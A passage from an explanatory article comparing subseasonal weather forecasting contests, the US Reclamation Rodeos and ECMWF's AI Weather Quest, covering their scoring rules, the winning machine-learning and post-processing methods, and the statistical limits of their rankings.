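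Real forecasts often capture some of the pattern of anomalies but still have larger errors than climatology. *Subseasonal Climate USA* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2021) scored forecasts for the whole contiguous United States from 2011 to 2020 by cosine similarity and root mean squared error. For temperature at weeks 3-4, the corrected CFSv2 forecast had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but its error was slightly larger than climatology's. For precipitation at the same horizon, its cosine similarity was 0.06, and climatology's error was 8% lower. Presumably the forecast anomalies were too large.

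The score does not subtract each map's own average before comparing the maps, so an entrant could also score well with a forecast that has no spatial pattern. A forecast of "one degree warmer than normal everywhere" scores m/√(m² + s²), where m is the average observed anomaly over the region and s is the spread of the anomalies around that average. If m is +1 degree and s is 2 degrees, the score is 0.45. Because the climate is warming and the baseline is fixed at 1981-2010, warm fortnights are more common than cold ones. If m were +1 in two fortnights out of three and −1 in the rest, with s still 2, the same forecast submitted every time would average 0.15. For comparison, the official CFSv2 benchmark averaged 0.159 for temperature at weeks 3-4 in the contest year.

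A forecaster can also score without knowing anything about the current weather because the 30-year average for a date is a noisy estimate of what is normal. The forecast and observed anomalies are both measured from this average, so its errors enter both maps with the same sign. Suppose there is no warming, years are independent, and a forecaster who knows the true normal submits it every time. If the variance of the weather at a point is σ², the forecast anomalies have variance σ²/30, the observed anomalies have variance 31σ²/30, and their covariance is σ²/30. The correlation between them is 1/√31, or about 0.18.

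The true normal is unknown, but forecasters can estimate it more closely by averaging over neighbouring dates and recent years. Mouatadid and colleagues tested one such method, Climatology++, which predicts a historical average and uses past performance to choose the window of dates and number of years. Its average cosine was 0.19 for temperature and 0.15 for precipitation at both horizons. At weeks 5-6, CFSv2 also scored 0.19 for temperature, but only 0.04 for precipitation. The results show that a forecast can score about 0.2 without any knowledge of the coming fortnight. They cover the whole country over ten years, however, so they do not show how much the Rodeo's entrants gained from better estimates of the normal.

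Plain climatology has no score because all its anomalies are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Mouatadid and colleagues leave its entry blank. This affected the Rodeo because entrants could miss up to two rounds per category, and the organisers filled the gaps with climatology. The natural convention is to score such a round as 0, which is better than either benchmark scored in its worst rounds.

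### Six finishers and three prize winners

Nowak, Cifelli and Brekke (2018) reported in *Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo* that teams were beating the benchmarks in three of the four categories about a quarter of the way through the year. The Bureau of Reclamation (2019) announced the results in March 2019, ten months after the last target period ended. Six teams had completed the year, and three of them shared $525,000.

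Salient, a team of an oceanographer and his twin engineer sons, won $250,000 for first place in both precipitation categories and for its hindcasts in both. They trained 50 small neural networks with randomly varied designs on global sea surface temperatures, and used the ten that did best on validation data.

The StillLearning team, which included Hwang, Orenstein, Cohen and Mackey, won $200,000. They took first place for temperature at weeks 3-4, second place for precipitation at weeks 5-6, and both temperature hindcast prizes. Their main method was a regression on weather observations, climate indices and the forecasts of other models, and they added past periods that resembled the present closely enough.

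Lupoa13 won $75,000 for second and third place in precipitation. They searched the historical record for four periods with similar global pressure patterns and blended the precipitation that had followed.

The prize list differs from the ranking by score. Brian Zimmerman, who entered alone as bgzimmerman, had the highest average in both temperature categories and was the only entrant to beat the benchmarks for temperature at weeks 5-6. The team PRXWX beat the benchmarks in the other three categories. Both withdrew before the awards because winners had to release their methods as open source, and they preferred to sell theirs together as part of a commercial forecast. Reclamation therefore gave no place prize for temperature at weeks 5-6, and StillLearning won first prize for weeks 3-4 without having the best score.

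Hwang and colleagues published the scores of the benchmarks and of the best live entrant in each category, next to those of three models of their own that they ran over the same 26 rounds (higher is better):

| Category | CFSv2 (official) | Damped persistence | Best live entrant | MultiLLR | AutoKNN | Ensemble of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, weeks 3-4 | 0.159 | 0.195 | 0.286 | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.345 |
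| Temperature, weeks 5-6 | 0.219 | −0.076 | 0.236 | 0.256 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
| Precipitation, weeks 3-4 | 0.071 | −0.146 | 0.214 | 0.160 | 0.216 | 0.236 |
| Precipitation, weeks 5-6 | 0.023 | −0.161 | 0.216 | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.232 |

Prizes were much harder to win in some categories than in others. For temperature at weeks 5-6, an entrant had to score above 0.219, and one team did. For precipitation at weeks 5-6, the threshold was 0.023. Damped persistence made a prize harder to win only for temperature at weeks 3-4, where it beat CFSv2. It scored below 0 in the other categories.

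Reversing the sign of every anomaly reverses the sign of the cosine, so an entrant who had submitted the opposite of damped persistence would have scored 0.146 and 0.161 for precipitation and beaten both benchmarks. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and it may not hold in other years, but it shows how low the precipitation benchmarks were that year.

A few rounds can also change a 26-round average substantially. Both benchmarks scored −0.8 or worse in at least one round in each precipitation category, while the ensemble's worst score was −0.4. Scoring −0.8 instead of 0 in one round lowers the average by 0.03, more than the ensemble's lead over the best live entrant in either precipitation category.

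### How Hwang and colleagues' models worked

*MultiLLR* is a linear regression that Hwang and colleagues fitted separately at each grid point, using only data from within eight weeks of the target's time of year. It starts with 20 candidate predictors for temperature or 23 for precipitation, such as recent temperature, air pressure, sea surface temperature and an average of several dynamical models. It then repeatedly removes the least useful predictor until any further removal would lower the average cosine on held-out years by more than 0.01. All grid points share the same predictors.

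*AutoKNN* uses only past values of the variable it forecasts. For each target date, it finds earlier dates whose preceding 60 days of anomaly maps were most similar to those from a 60-day period a year before the target. Its predictors are the observations from those earlier dates and a few recent maps. For target dates after 2015, it mostly selected temperature maps from after 2010, which Hwang and colleagues link to the record warmth of recent years. Drawing on recent years captures the warming trend, which improves the method's score because anomalies are measured against a 1981-2010 baseline.

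To combine the two models, Hwang and colleagues scaled each forecast map to length 1 and averaged them. They proved that the combination scores higher than the average of the separate scores whenever that average is positive. The average of two different maps of length 1 is shorter than 1, and the combination's score, which is a cosine, equals the average score divided by this shorter length. If each model scores 0.30 and the cosine between their forecasts is 0.5, the averaged map has length √0.75 = 0.87, and the combination scores 0.30 ÷ 0.87 = 0.35. This is close to what happened for temperature at weeks 3-4. The better model alone can still beat the combination, because the proof only compares the combination with the average of the two scores.

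The comparison with the live entrants is not quite fair, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. Their models stayed the same all year, while the entrants' systems may have changed. The entrants also had to submit their forecasts before the outcomes occurred. Hwang and colleagues fitted each model only to data from before the forecast's issue date, but they published after the contest year, so its outcomes could have influenced which designs they kept.

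StillLearning's record suggests that this made a difference. Only Zimmerman beat the benchmarks for temperature at weeks 5-6, so StillLearning's live forecasts cannot have averaged more than CFSv2's 0.219. Largely the same people later published models that score between 0.256 and 0.303 on the same rounds. Some of that gain is probably real improvement, since a year of work ought to help, but the contest did not test it.

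### Replaying the contest over seven years

Hwang and colleagues also ran their models on the same calendar for every year from 2011 to 2017, where "2011" means the 26 rounds from 18 April 2011 to 17 April 2012. These runs are hindcasts in the strict sense. The table gives the results for temperature at weeks 3-4.

| Year | MultiLLR | AutoKNN | Ensemble | Reconstructed CFSv2 | Ensemble's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
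| 2011 | 0.270 | 0.366 | 0.353 | 0.460 | −0.107 |
| 2012 | 0.147 | 0.314 | 0.255 | 0.140 | +0.115 |
| 2013 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.185 | 0.286 | −0.101 |
| 2014 | 0.197 | 0.278 | 0.294 | 0.302 | −0.008 |
| 2015 | 0.351 | 0.389 | 0.427 | 0.286 | +0.141 |
| 2016 | 0.265 | 0.350 | 0.347 | 0.249 | +0.098 |
| 2017 (contest year) | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.345 | 0.068 | +0.278 |
| All years | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.315 | 0.256 | +0.059 |

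The ensemble beat the government's model, CFSv2, in four of the seven years. Its lead in the contest year, 2017, was about twice the next largest and accounts for two-thirds of its total lead over the seven years. Without 2017, the averages are 0.310 for the ensemble and 0.287 for CFSv2. The ensemble's advantage in those six years was small and unreliable, so judging it only by the contest year, when it scored five times as high as CFSv2, would have greatly overstated its advantage.

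The contest year, 2017, was also the only one of the seven in which the team's MultiLLR model beat its AutoKNN model. If two entrants had each submitted one of these models to the Rodeo, the entrant with the weaker method would have finished ahead.

The year 2017 was unusual mostly because CFSv2 performed poorly. The ensemble's skill of 0.345 was close to its seven-year average, but the reconstructed CFSv2 scored only 0.068, compared with an average of 0.256. An entrant can therefore look very skillful partly because the benchmark had a bad year.

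The replay also used a reconstruction of the official benchmark. NOAA's public archive keeps only one of the four starting states from which CFSv2 makes its forecasts, and the agency deletes the rest after a week, so Hwang and colleagues averaged eight forecasts instead of 32. They describe the result as similarly competitive, but in the contest year the official version scored 0.159, more than twice as much as the reconstruction, and was also ahead in the other three categories. The ensemble's lead in 2017 was 0.278 over the reconstruction, 0.186 over the official forecast and 0.150 over damped persistence, the stronger benchmark that year. How the official version would have done in the other six years is unknown. If it was usually better than the reconstruction, the ensemble's average lead of 0.059 would be smaller.

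The evidence for the other categories is stronger. The ensemble beat the reconstruction in five of seven years for temperature at weeks 5-6, in six for precipitation at weeks 3-4 and in all seven for precipitation at weeks 5-6. Its average skill for precipitation over all years was 0.192 at weeks 3-4, against 0.086 for the reconstruction, and 0.178 against 0.069 at weeks 5-6. Luck is an unlikely explanation for thirteen wins out of fourteen for precipitation, even though the two horizons cover mostly the same weather.

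The percentages can still be misleading. Hwang and colleagues report improvements of 40-50% for temperature and 129-169% for precipitation, which they calculated by adding CFSv2 to the ensemble and comparing the result with the reconstruction. A 129% improvement on a score of 0.086 gives about 0.2, not much more than a better estimate of the normal could achieve alone.

The same method's score varied widely from year to year. The ensemble's score for precipitation at weeks 3-4 ranged from 0.053 in 2015 to 0.398 in 2012, and AutoKNN's at weeks 5-6 ranged from −0.093 to 0.394. The differences between live entrants who did well in 2017 were probably much smaller than these swings. The swings affect rankings less than scores because all entrants face the same weather, but the reversal of MultiLLR and AutoKNN shows that they can affect rankings too.

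Results for the West may not hold for other regions or scores. When Mouatadid and colleagues adapted AutoKNN to minimise squared error and ran it over the whole contiguous United States for 2011 to 2020, its average cosine for temperature at weeks 3-4 was 0.124, half that of CFSv2. In the western replay it had been ahead, with 0.311 against 0.256. The region, dates, benchmark and training target all changed, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. Mackey, Cohen and Orenstein continued to work on subseasonal forecasting, including on *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026).

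### Rodeo II: 26 sprints

Reclamation tried to attract more people to the second Rodeo, which ran from 2019 to 2020 on Topcoder, a programming contest platform that Nowak had suggested in 2017. The first Rodeo had provided no training data, but for the second the organisers started from the dataset that Hwang and colleagues had built and released.

The series began with a warm-up on past data, in which Topcoder ran entrants' code on hidden dates after 2016. To prevent leakage, Topcoder's *Rodeo II Challenge* banned all data except the supplied files, even the full version of the dataset they came from.

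The live phase had 26 "sprints" in each of the four categories, with deadlines from 15 October 2019 to 29 September 2020. According to Topcoder's *Rodeo II Sprint*, a team could enter any number of them. The top five in each sprint won between $100 and $500, whether or not they beat a benchmark. Larger prizes for each quarter and for the whole year, up to $25,000, went only to entrants who beat both NOAA's forecast and a winning system from the first Rodeo. Entrants could miss four sprints over the year and still compete for the annual prizes, and Topcoder replaced the missing forecasts with the 1981-2010 average.

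The most important change was the score. Topcoder used the root mean squared error over the 514 points, in degrees or millimetres, so the size of the forecast anomalies now mattered. Doubling the anomalies in the three-point example would raise the error from 1.41 to 2.08 degrees. When the coming fortnight is hard to predict, the best strategy under this score is to stay close to climatology. Replacing a missed forecast with climatology is therefore a much milder penalty than it sounds.

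The gaps between the leading entrants were very small. Topcoder's *Rodeo II* lists the warm-up results as scores out of 100, calculated as 100/(0.1 × error + 1), so the errors can be recovered from the scores. For temperature at weeks 3-4, the winner's typical error was 2.48 degrees and the fifth-placed entrant's was 2.52. For precipitation at weeks 5-6, the corresponding errors were 20.7 mm and 20.8 mm. Winning errors were no larger at weeks 5-6 than at weeks 3-4, which suggests that even the best entrants knew little about the particular fortnight at either horizon. One entrant, gardn999, finished in the top three in all four categories. That would be unlikely if the order were random, so it is a sign of ability, though all four results come from the same test dates.

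In the live phase, the methods that did well were mostly simple. *Enhancing Western United States Sub-Seasonal Forecasts* (Nowak, 2020) lists six of the top performers. Three used an enhanced climatology, one post-processed CFSv2, one used a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and one used Prophet, a Facebook program that adds up a trend and seasonal cycles. None was a neural network like Salient's, which had won both precipitation categories in the first Rodeo and now served as a benchmark. The change to squared error is one plausible reason simple methods did well, since it penalizes large errors heavily and averages of past weather tend to avoid them, but the entrants and the year were also different.

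Tests over a longer period support the view that the winners' advantage was small. In the ten-year comparison by Mouatadid and colleagues, Prophet's precipitation errors at weeks 3-4 were 8.4% lower than CFSv2's, while climatology's were 7.8% lower. Errors from Salient 2.0, an updated version of the first Rodeo's winner, were 3.0% lower. Salient 2.0 did well in 2020, which Mouatadid and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to forecast too little rain, since that year was unusually dry.

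### Learning from scores that arrive late

Rodeo II had the same calendar and therefore the same delays. In January 2020 the Bureau of Reclamation reported that teams had submitted six forecasts, of which it had scored four. The first-quarter result for weeks 5-6 depended on a target period that ended on 17 February, when ten of the 26 sprints had already closed. Teams had little time left to benefit from adjusting their methods in response to their scores.

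Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, studied this problem with the same four forecasting tasks. They consider a forecaster who has several models and adjusts the weight on each as scores come in. The forecaster's *regret* is the extra loss compared with the best fixed weighting, which is known only afterwards. If there are T rounds and each score arrives D rounds later than it would without delay, the smallest regret that a forecaster can guarantee in the worst case grows in proportion to

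√((D + 1) × T).

On the Rodeo's calendar, D is 2 for weeks 3-4 and 3 for weeks 5-6, so the delay multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1.7 and 2, respectively. A forecaster would need three times as many rounds for weeks 3-4, and four times as many for weeks 5-6, to bring the regret per round down to what it would be with immediate scores. For weeks 5-6, that means four years of contests instead of one.

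An older way to handle the delay is to have D + 1 separate learners take turns, so that each receives its last score before it acts again. With 26 rounds and D = 3, each learner would see only six or seven scores. Flaspohler and colleagues instead use a single learner that sees all the scores and guesses the ones that haven't arrived, for example by assuming that the latest known result will repeat. A good guess removes much of the regret the delay adds, and even with a bad guess the regret stays within the same worst-case rate.

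In practice there may be little to gain from adjusting the weights. Mouatadid and colleagues combined three simple models, either with equal weights or with weights that one of Flaspohler and colleagues' algorithms updated as scores arrived. Over ten years of weekly forecasts, updating the weights changed the reduction in error by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any category, and the average cosine was slightly lower in all four. For precipitation the three models had nearly equal errors, so changing their weights could make little difference. For temperature at weeks 3-4 one model was clearly weaker, with Climatology++ cutting CFSv2's error by only 2%, against 6% for each of the other two. Even there the updated weights gained just 0.2 points over equal ones. An entrant with a much worse model might gain more, but 26 late and noisy scores can reveal only large differences.

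## Weekly global forecasts: the AI Weather Quest

The AI Weather Quest covers roughly the same range as the Rodeo, three to four weeks ahead, but its entrants issue probabilistic forecasts for the whole globe every week. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with one of the world's most accurate dynamical models, launched it to find out how well machine learning works at this range. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, endorses the Quest and organised its own subseasonal AI challenge in 2021. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), progress in that challenge was modest.

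### The rules

Each round's issue date is a Thursday. Entrants forecast average temperature near the ground, average sea-level pressure and total precipitation for two target weeks: days 19 to 25 ("week 3") and days 26 to 32 ("week 4"), counting the Thursday as day 1. In the first round, on 14 August 2025, the target weeks were 1 to 7 September and 8 to 14 September. As in the Rodeo, the second target period of one round is the first of the next, so entrants forecast almost every week twice. A year has 52 rounds, in four competitive periods of 13.

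The forecasts cover a 1.5-degree grid of about 29,000 points. At each point, entrants give the probability that the week will fall into each quintile, from the coldest fifth of past weeks for that place and time of year to the warmest. ECMWF sets the boundaries between quintiles from 100 past values, taken from five dates around the target date in each of the previous 20 years.

The competition uses the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), with climatology (20% for every category) as the benchmark. A forecaster who could correctly give the five categories probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, in ascending or descending order, at every point in every week would have an expected RPSS of about 0.08. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, pressure counts everywhere, but temperature and precipitation count only over land, and precipitation is excluded where it is almost always dry. For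 a whole period, ECMWF adds up the scores over all weeks and places before dividing by climatology's total, which limits the incentive to misreport probabilities.

Entrants may use any data and any method, including corrections to ECMWF's own forecasts. A team can enter three models, and ECMWF ranks the team by its best one.

To appear in a period's final ranking, a team must submit forecasts from the same model in all 13 rounds, and for the ranking averaged over variables it must forecast all three. ECMWF does not fill gaps with climatology, as the Rodeo's organisers did. This keeps the comparison fair but excludes most teams. In autumn 2025, 13 of 35 teams qualified, and in winter 18 of 37. (Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, label the 13 and 18 as models, but ECMWF's award slides count them as teams.)

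The Quest's advisory board discussed relaxing the rule in January 2026. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026) records that teams with technical problems could already email missing forecasts, and that similar contests tolerate one missed submission per period. The organisers said they could not change the rule during the first year but would consider it for the second. The second-year rules still require all 13 rounds. Allowing one missed round would have lowered the leading teams' scores only slightly. If ECMWF filled the missed round with climatology, an entrant averaging 0.060 would drop to about 0.055, while an entrant with a negative average would improve its score by skipping a round.

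### Results from autumn 2025 to summer 2026

In autumn, five entries beat climatology at both horizons when scores were averaged over the three variables. MicroDuet, from a Microsoft-led team called MicroEnsemble, came first for every variable at both horizons. Guan and colleagues, who built it, report that it also beat the dynamical models of six forecasting centres and the average of all six. CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, came second.

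Precipitation was the hardest variable for the dynamical models. All six scored below climatology, but the average of their forecasts scored above it. MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07, about twice the score of the six-model average at week 3 and three times at week 4.

In winter, seven of the 18 ranked teams beat climatology, a forecast of 20% for every category every week. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) lists them as MicroEnsemble, LP, AIFS, CMAandFDU, UWAtmos, CliMA and an anonymous team. MicroDuet led again at both horizons and was the only entry to beat the six-model average on all three variables. LP, the entry of Lu Peng at the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, was second at week 3 and third at week 4. ECMWF's team, AIFS, was third at week 3 and fourth at week 4.

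The leaders seem to have changed in spring 2026. CLINT, a European team, led the first week 3 table. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers who presented their work in June. MicroEnsemble was not among them, which suggests that it had lost its lead, though ECMWF may have left it out because the board had asked in January for a wider range of teams.

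ECMWF invited three teams, CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT, to present at the annual awards on 24 September 2026, after the summer period. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists the three without ranking them. By then more than 45 teams had competed.

The number of models that beat climatology grew over the year, and the organisers changed their explanation for the growth. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) attributes the autumn growth to better models rather than weather that was easier to forecast, because the scores of three models that had competed throughout stayed level. In August 2026 a board member asked how much of the growth came from new participants. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that the number of skilful models among those that had entered at least 80% of rounds was fairly stable, and that most of the growth came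 from new models. The organisers also found that skill was especially high during some weather periods, including that year's El Niño–Southern Oscillation event (a slow swing in Pacific sea temperatures) and recent heatwaves.

This count probably understates how much the existing teams improved. If a team replaced one of its three models with a better one under a new name, the replacement counted as a new model.

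### How MicroDuet works

MicroDuet builds on ECMWF's dynamical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which produces 101 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The share of these forecasts that falls into each category gives a rough probability for that category, but the model has systematic errors, such as being too warm in some regions. MicroDuet uses two programs to correct these errors.

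One is PoET, a neural network with about 27 million parameters. It takes the ensemble's forecasts together as input and outputs a corrected version of each. The team trained it on ECMWF's hindcasts for 2004 to 2022.

The other is probabilistic bias correction (PBC), which changes the probabilities directly. It developed from the method in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, which corrected single-number forecasts. PBC makes two corrections and averages them:

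- *Debias++* subtracts the model's average past error. Suppose that at one place and time of year the model has given the coldest category an average probability of 30% over the past 20 years, but such weeks occurred only 20% of the time. If the model now gives 45%, Debias++ lowers it to 35%. To decide how many weeks around the date to average over, it checks which choice would have scored best in the last three years.
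- *Persistence++* fits a regression at each grid point. It predicts the outcome from the model's forecast, the frequency of that outcome in the past 20 years, and what happened in two recent weeks.

The team then used results from 2024 to choose how to combine the programs for each variable. For temperature, MicroDuet averages the results of applying PBC to the IFS and to PoET's output. For precipitation, it uses only PBC applied to the IFS, and for pressure, only PBC applied to PoET's output.

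In hindcasts for 2016 to 2024, PBC raised the temperature skill of ECMWF's standard corrected forecasts by 26-37%, but the starting skill was only 0.07 to 0.10, so the gain was about 0.03. PBC also works on data-driven models. It doubled the average skill of ECMWF's AI model for 2025 from 0.03 to about 0.06.

As in the Rodeo, a forecaster can also score better on temperature just by allowing for the warming trend. The quintile boundaries describe the climate of about ten years ago, so the warmest category occurs more than 20% of the time.

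MicroEnsemble includes Lester Mackey, Paulo Orenstein and Judah Cohen, who were members of StillLearning when it won a prize in the first Rodeo. They also entered PBC on its own in the Quest under the name StillLearning. Doing well in two live contests eight years apart, with different regions, scores and rivals, is some evidence of lasting ability. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had picked the team before the Quest began, because a fair count would include any Rodeo entrants who did badly in the Quest.

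MicroDuet's first place in winter is clearer evidence, because it was already the favourite by then. If the seven teams above climatology had been equally good, MicroEnsemble would have had a one-in-seven chance of ranking first. Beating them at both horizons adds little evidence, since the two horizons share almost all their target weeks.

### Data-driven, post-processing and hybrid systems

In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) sorted the models that qualified in autumn or winter by type. Their chart shows 19 data-driven models, 8 post-processing models, 7 hybrids and 4 of unknown type. Data-driven models use only past observations and reconstructions of past weather, post-processing models correct dynamical forecasts, and hybrids combine dynamical forecasts and observations in one machine-learning system. They compared the best model of each type with the IFS over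 both periods. MicroDuet was significantly better than the IFS for all three variables at both horizons. The best data-driven and hybrid models were significantly better only for precipitation.

The categories are not entirely distinct. Talib and colleagues call LP's model a hybrid, but Lu Peng's description fits their definition of post-processing. LP calculates two sets of probabilities from the IFS ensemble and blends them, without any training. The first set comes from comparing the forecasts with quintiles from the model's own hindcasts, which is ECMWF's standard correction. The second comes from comparing them with observed quintiles, after subtracting the past few weeks' average error from the temperature and pressure forecasts. The precipitation method took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

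LP's scores for winter, which Lu Peng presented at ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026), show where the advantage came from (the averages are simple means of the three variables):

| Variable | LP, week 3 | IFS, week 3 | LP, week 4 | IFS, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
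| Average | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

Precipitation accounts for about three-quarters of LP's lead at week 3 and nearly all of it at week 4. The IFS was better for pressure at both horizons.

The precipitation benchmark was also weaker than it needed to be. The standard correction helps the IFS a lot for temperature and pressure, but Guan and colleagues found that it hurts precipitation. In their hindcasts for 2016 to 2024, the uncorrected precipitation forecasts had a skill of about 0.02, and the corrected ones were near zero. LP likewise found that observed quintiles worked better for precipitation than the model's own. Precipitation was the one variable where every type of system beat the IFS, and part of machine learning's advantage there comes from a correction that ECMWF could leave out. LP's lead of 0.05 is too large for the correction to explain fully.

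ECMWF's AIFS entries are the strongest test of a purely data-driven approach. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes the version entered as AIFSgaia, a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere today and yesterday, predicts the change over the next 24 hours, and repeats this until it reaches the target week. Random noise inside the network makes each run different, and 200 runs form the ensemble. The data contain many one-day steps to train on, but small errors add up as the steps are repeated over a month. The team therefore used 24-hour steps instead of the six-hour steps in ECMWF's shorter-range AI model, which cuts the number of steps by three-quarters.

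Over 29 weeks of live forecasts, AIFSgaia's average RPSS was slightly higher than that of the IFS, but Schloer and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The IFS was better for temperature, the two were level for pressure, and AIFSgaia was significantly better for precipitation at week 3. They caution that six months is a short test. Even a tie is impressive, though, since a month-long forecast takes the AI model about 200 times less energy. (It also works at a much coarser resolution.)

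### What the significance tests compared

Talib and colleagues plot each model's RPSS week by week and fill in the markers where it differs significantly from the IFS's, according to a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Each week gives only one global score per model, so a separate test for each week would have to pair something else, such as the scores at thousands of grid points.

Two other descriptions indicate that the organisers paired scores by week. In ECMWF's winter slides, filled markers mean "significant across all weeks". Guan and colleagues, who include Talib and Schloer from the team behind ECMWF's analysis, report that the tests ran across the 26 weeks of the two periods. Each test therefore pairs a model's global RPSS for each week with the IFS's for the same week, and gives one result for each model, variable and horizon.

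The test ranks the 26 weekly differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the weeks that the IFS won. The ranks total 351, so if the models were equally good, each should get about half. For a model to be significantly better than the IFS at the 5% level, the IFS's ranks must total 98 or less. A model can pass by winning 20 of the 26 weeks, or fewer if its losses are small.

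Pairing the models' scores by week is much better than pairing them by grid point, because a test that treated thousands of neighbouring grid points as independent would make almost any difference look significant. Weeks are not fully independent either, because a slow pattern such as El Niño can give the same model an advantage for months.

Talib and colleagues also picked the best model of each type using the same 26 weeks on which they tested it. This makes all the chosen models look better than they are, and the effect is larger for the best of 19 models than for the best of 8. They made 18 comparisons (three models, three variables, two horizons), of which about one would be significant by luck if no model differed from the IFS. MicroDuet was significantly different in all six of its comparisons, and this result is still convincing because the model topped the autumn ranking and so would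 have been chosen before the winter rounds began.

ECMWF organises the contest, provides the main benchmark and enters its own models, and members of three competing teams sat on the advisory board in August 2026. These ties are unlikely to have affected the scores, since ECMWF publishes its evaluation code and all the forecasts, so anyone can recalculate them. They could more easily have influenced the choice of variables, scoring methods and benchmarks.

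### What a global average hides

The tropics, from 30°S to 30°N, cover half the Earth's surface, so they have half the weight in the global pressure score. The region that ECMWF defines as Europe has about 3%. An entrant could produce by far the best forecasts for Europe and still rise very little in the ranking.

How AI models compare with dynamical models varies widely by region. In autumn, ECMWF found that the mean of the AI models had more skill globally than the mean of the dynamical models on every variable. The biggest gains were in the tropics, especially for pressure around Indonesia, but AI did worse in other parts of the tropics. Schloer and colleagues found almost the opposite when they compared AIFSgaia with the IFS. For temperature and pressure at week 3, AIFSgaia was significantly better over Europe and Eurasia and significantly worse over the tropical Pacific. They also warn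 that the precipitation gains in some dry regions may look larger than they are, because the relative score exaggerates differences where little rain falls.

Averaging over variables can hide differences in skill as much as averaging over places does. Fahamu, a team at a climate centre in Kenya, ran a public version of ECMWF's AI model on rented computers for about $40 a week. In the eighth week of autumn its pressure forecast had an RPSS of 0.204, but its precipitation forecast scored −1.002. This pulled its average down to −0.271, a figure of little use to someone who needed only the pressure forecast. Precipitation was the problem in every week that Fahamu reported.

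At the January 2026 meeting, the board recommended a disclaimer on the leaderboards that no single measure can capture a model's overall performance. It also wanted readers to know the strengths of physical models, above all that their forecasts are physically consistent. MicroDuet, by contrast, calculates probabilities separately for each variable and place, so its forecasts can show that a wet week is likely in two neighbouring river basins but not how likely both are to flood together. A dynamical model produces 101 complete versions of the weather, so a user can count those in which both basins flood. One board member suggested scoring consistency directly, for instance by checking whether rainfall fits the pressure pattern, but the board thought this would be hard to add to the Quest.

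For the winter awards, ECMWF also scored regional temperature forecasts for three cold spells in January 2026, in Europe, Eurasia and North America. AIFShera, another of ECMWF's entries, did relatively well in all three. It also did well over the northern mid-latitudes as a whole. That result is stronger evidence because ECMWF chose the cold spells after they had happened.

### Changes for the second year

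ECMWF decided to continue the Quest as a long-term benchmark. It is introducing changes in stages (ECMWF, 2026). Autumn 2026 was a "bridge period" with the old variables and unscored trials of two new ones. The new variables are scored from the winter period, which began on 12 November.

One new variable is the number of tropical storm days, in three categories, for ocean basins where storms are in season. The other is the phase of the Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO), a band of cloud and rain that travels eastward around the tropics over one to two months and affects weather far away. The MJO is one of the few sources of predictability at this range. ECMWF scores it only on the Thursday of each target week, so a 13-week period gives 13 outcomes per horizon, and outcomes in consecutive weeks will often be the same because the MJO changes slowly. MJO rankings for a single period will therefore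 be much noisier than temperature rankings.

The leaderboards will show regional scores and each model's type, which addresses some of the board's concerns. In the first year, ECMWF calculated scores for five latitude bands and six continental regions but published them in separate spreadsheets. ECMWF also plans to add the average of the data-driven models as a benchmark. Judging by the six dynamical models, this average will be harder to beat than most single models.

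ECMWF will now also release the forecasts as soon as each round closes, instead of after 13 weeks. This helps weather services that want to use them, but it may make the ranking harder to interpret. Each Thursday's week 3 forecasts cover the same days as the previous Thursday's week 4 forecasts, so an entrant can download its rivals' week 4 forecasts and blend them into its own week 3 forecasts before the next deadline. A good blend is useful to the public, but its score is a weaker measure of the entrant's own model.

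### From winning to operational use

MicroEnsemble designed PBC for routine use, released its code, and showed that it improves forecasts that ECMWF already makes. But when a participant proposed that ECMWF work with the top teams towards operational deployment, ECMWF told the board in January 2026 that this was unlikely. ECMWF is currently extending its own AI model, AIFS, to this range, and that work does not include post-processing, the most successful type of entry in the first two periods. The board asked ECMWF to keep thinking about other ways to collaborate.

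Entering a contest is also easier than running a forecast service. MicroEnsemble had to produce forecasts at weekends because ECMWF's data reached it late. CMAandFDU's data-driven model could only start from Monday's weather because its input data arrive with a delay. Even ECMWF did not enter the version of its AI model that it intends to use in operations. Its entry, AIFSgaia, was trained only on a reconstruction of past weather, while the operational version was also trained on ECMWF's real-time analyses. When Schloer and colleagues tested the operational version on the Quest's weeks, they had to start it from the reconstruction, and it scored slightly lower than AIFSgaia. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the operational version will perform in daily use.

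National weather services face other obstacles. The board noted in August 2026 that some do not make subseasonal forecasts, some smaller ones focus on local weather, and many may lack computing power. LP's method needs almost no computing power, so it may be easier for them to adopt than the other methods near the top of the ranking. Talib and colleagues consider it a key remaining challenge to turn better scores into guidance that these services can issue.

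## Twelve four-week rounds on financial markets: the M6 competition

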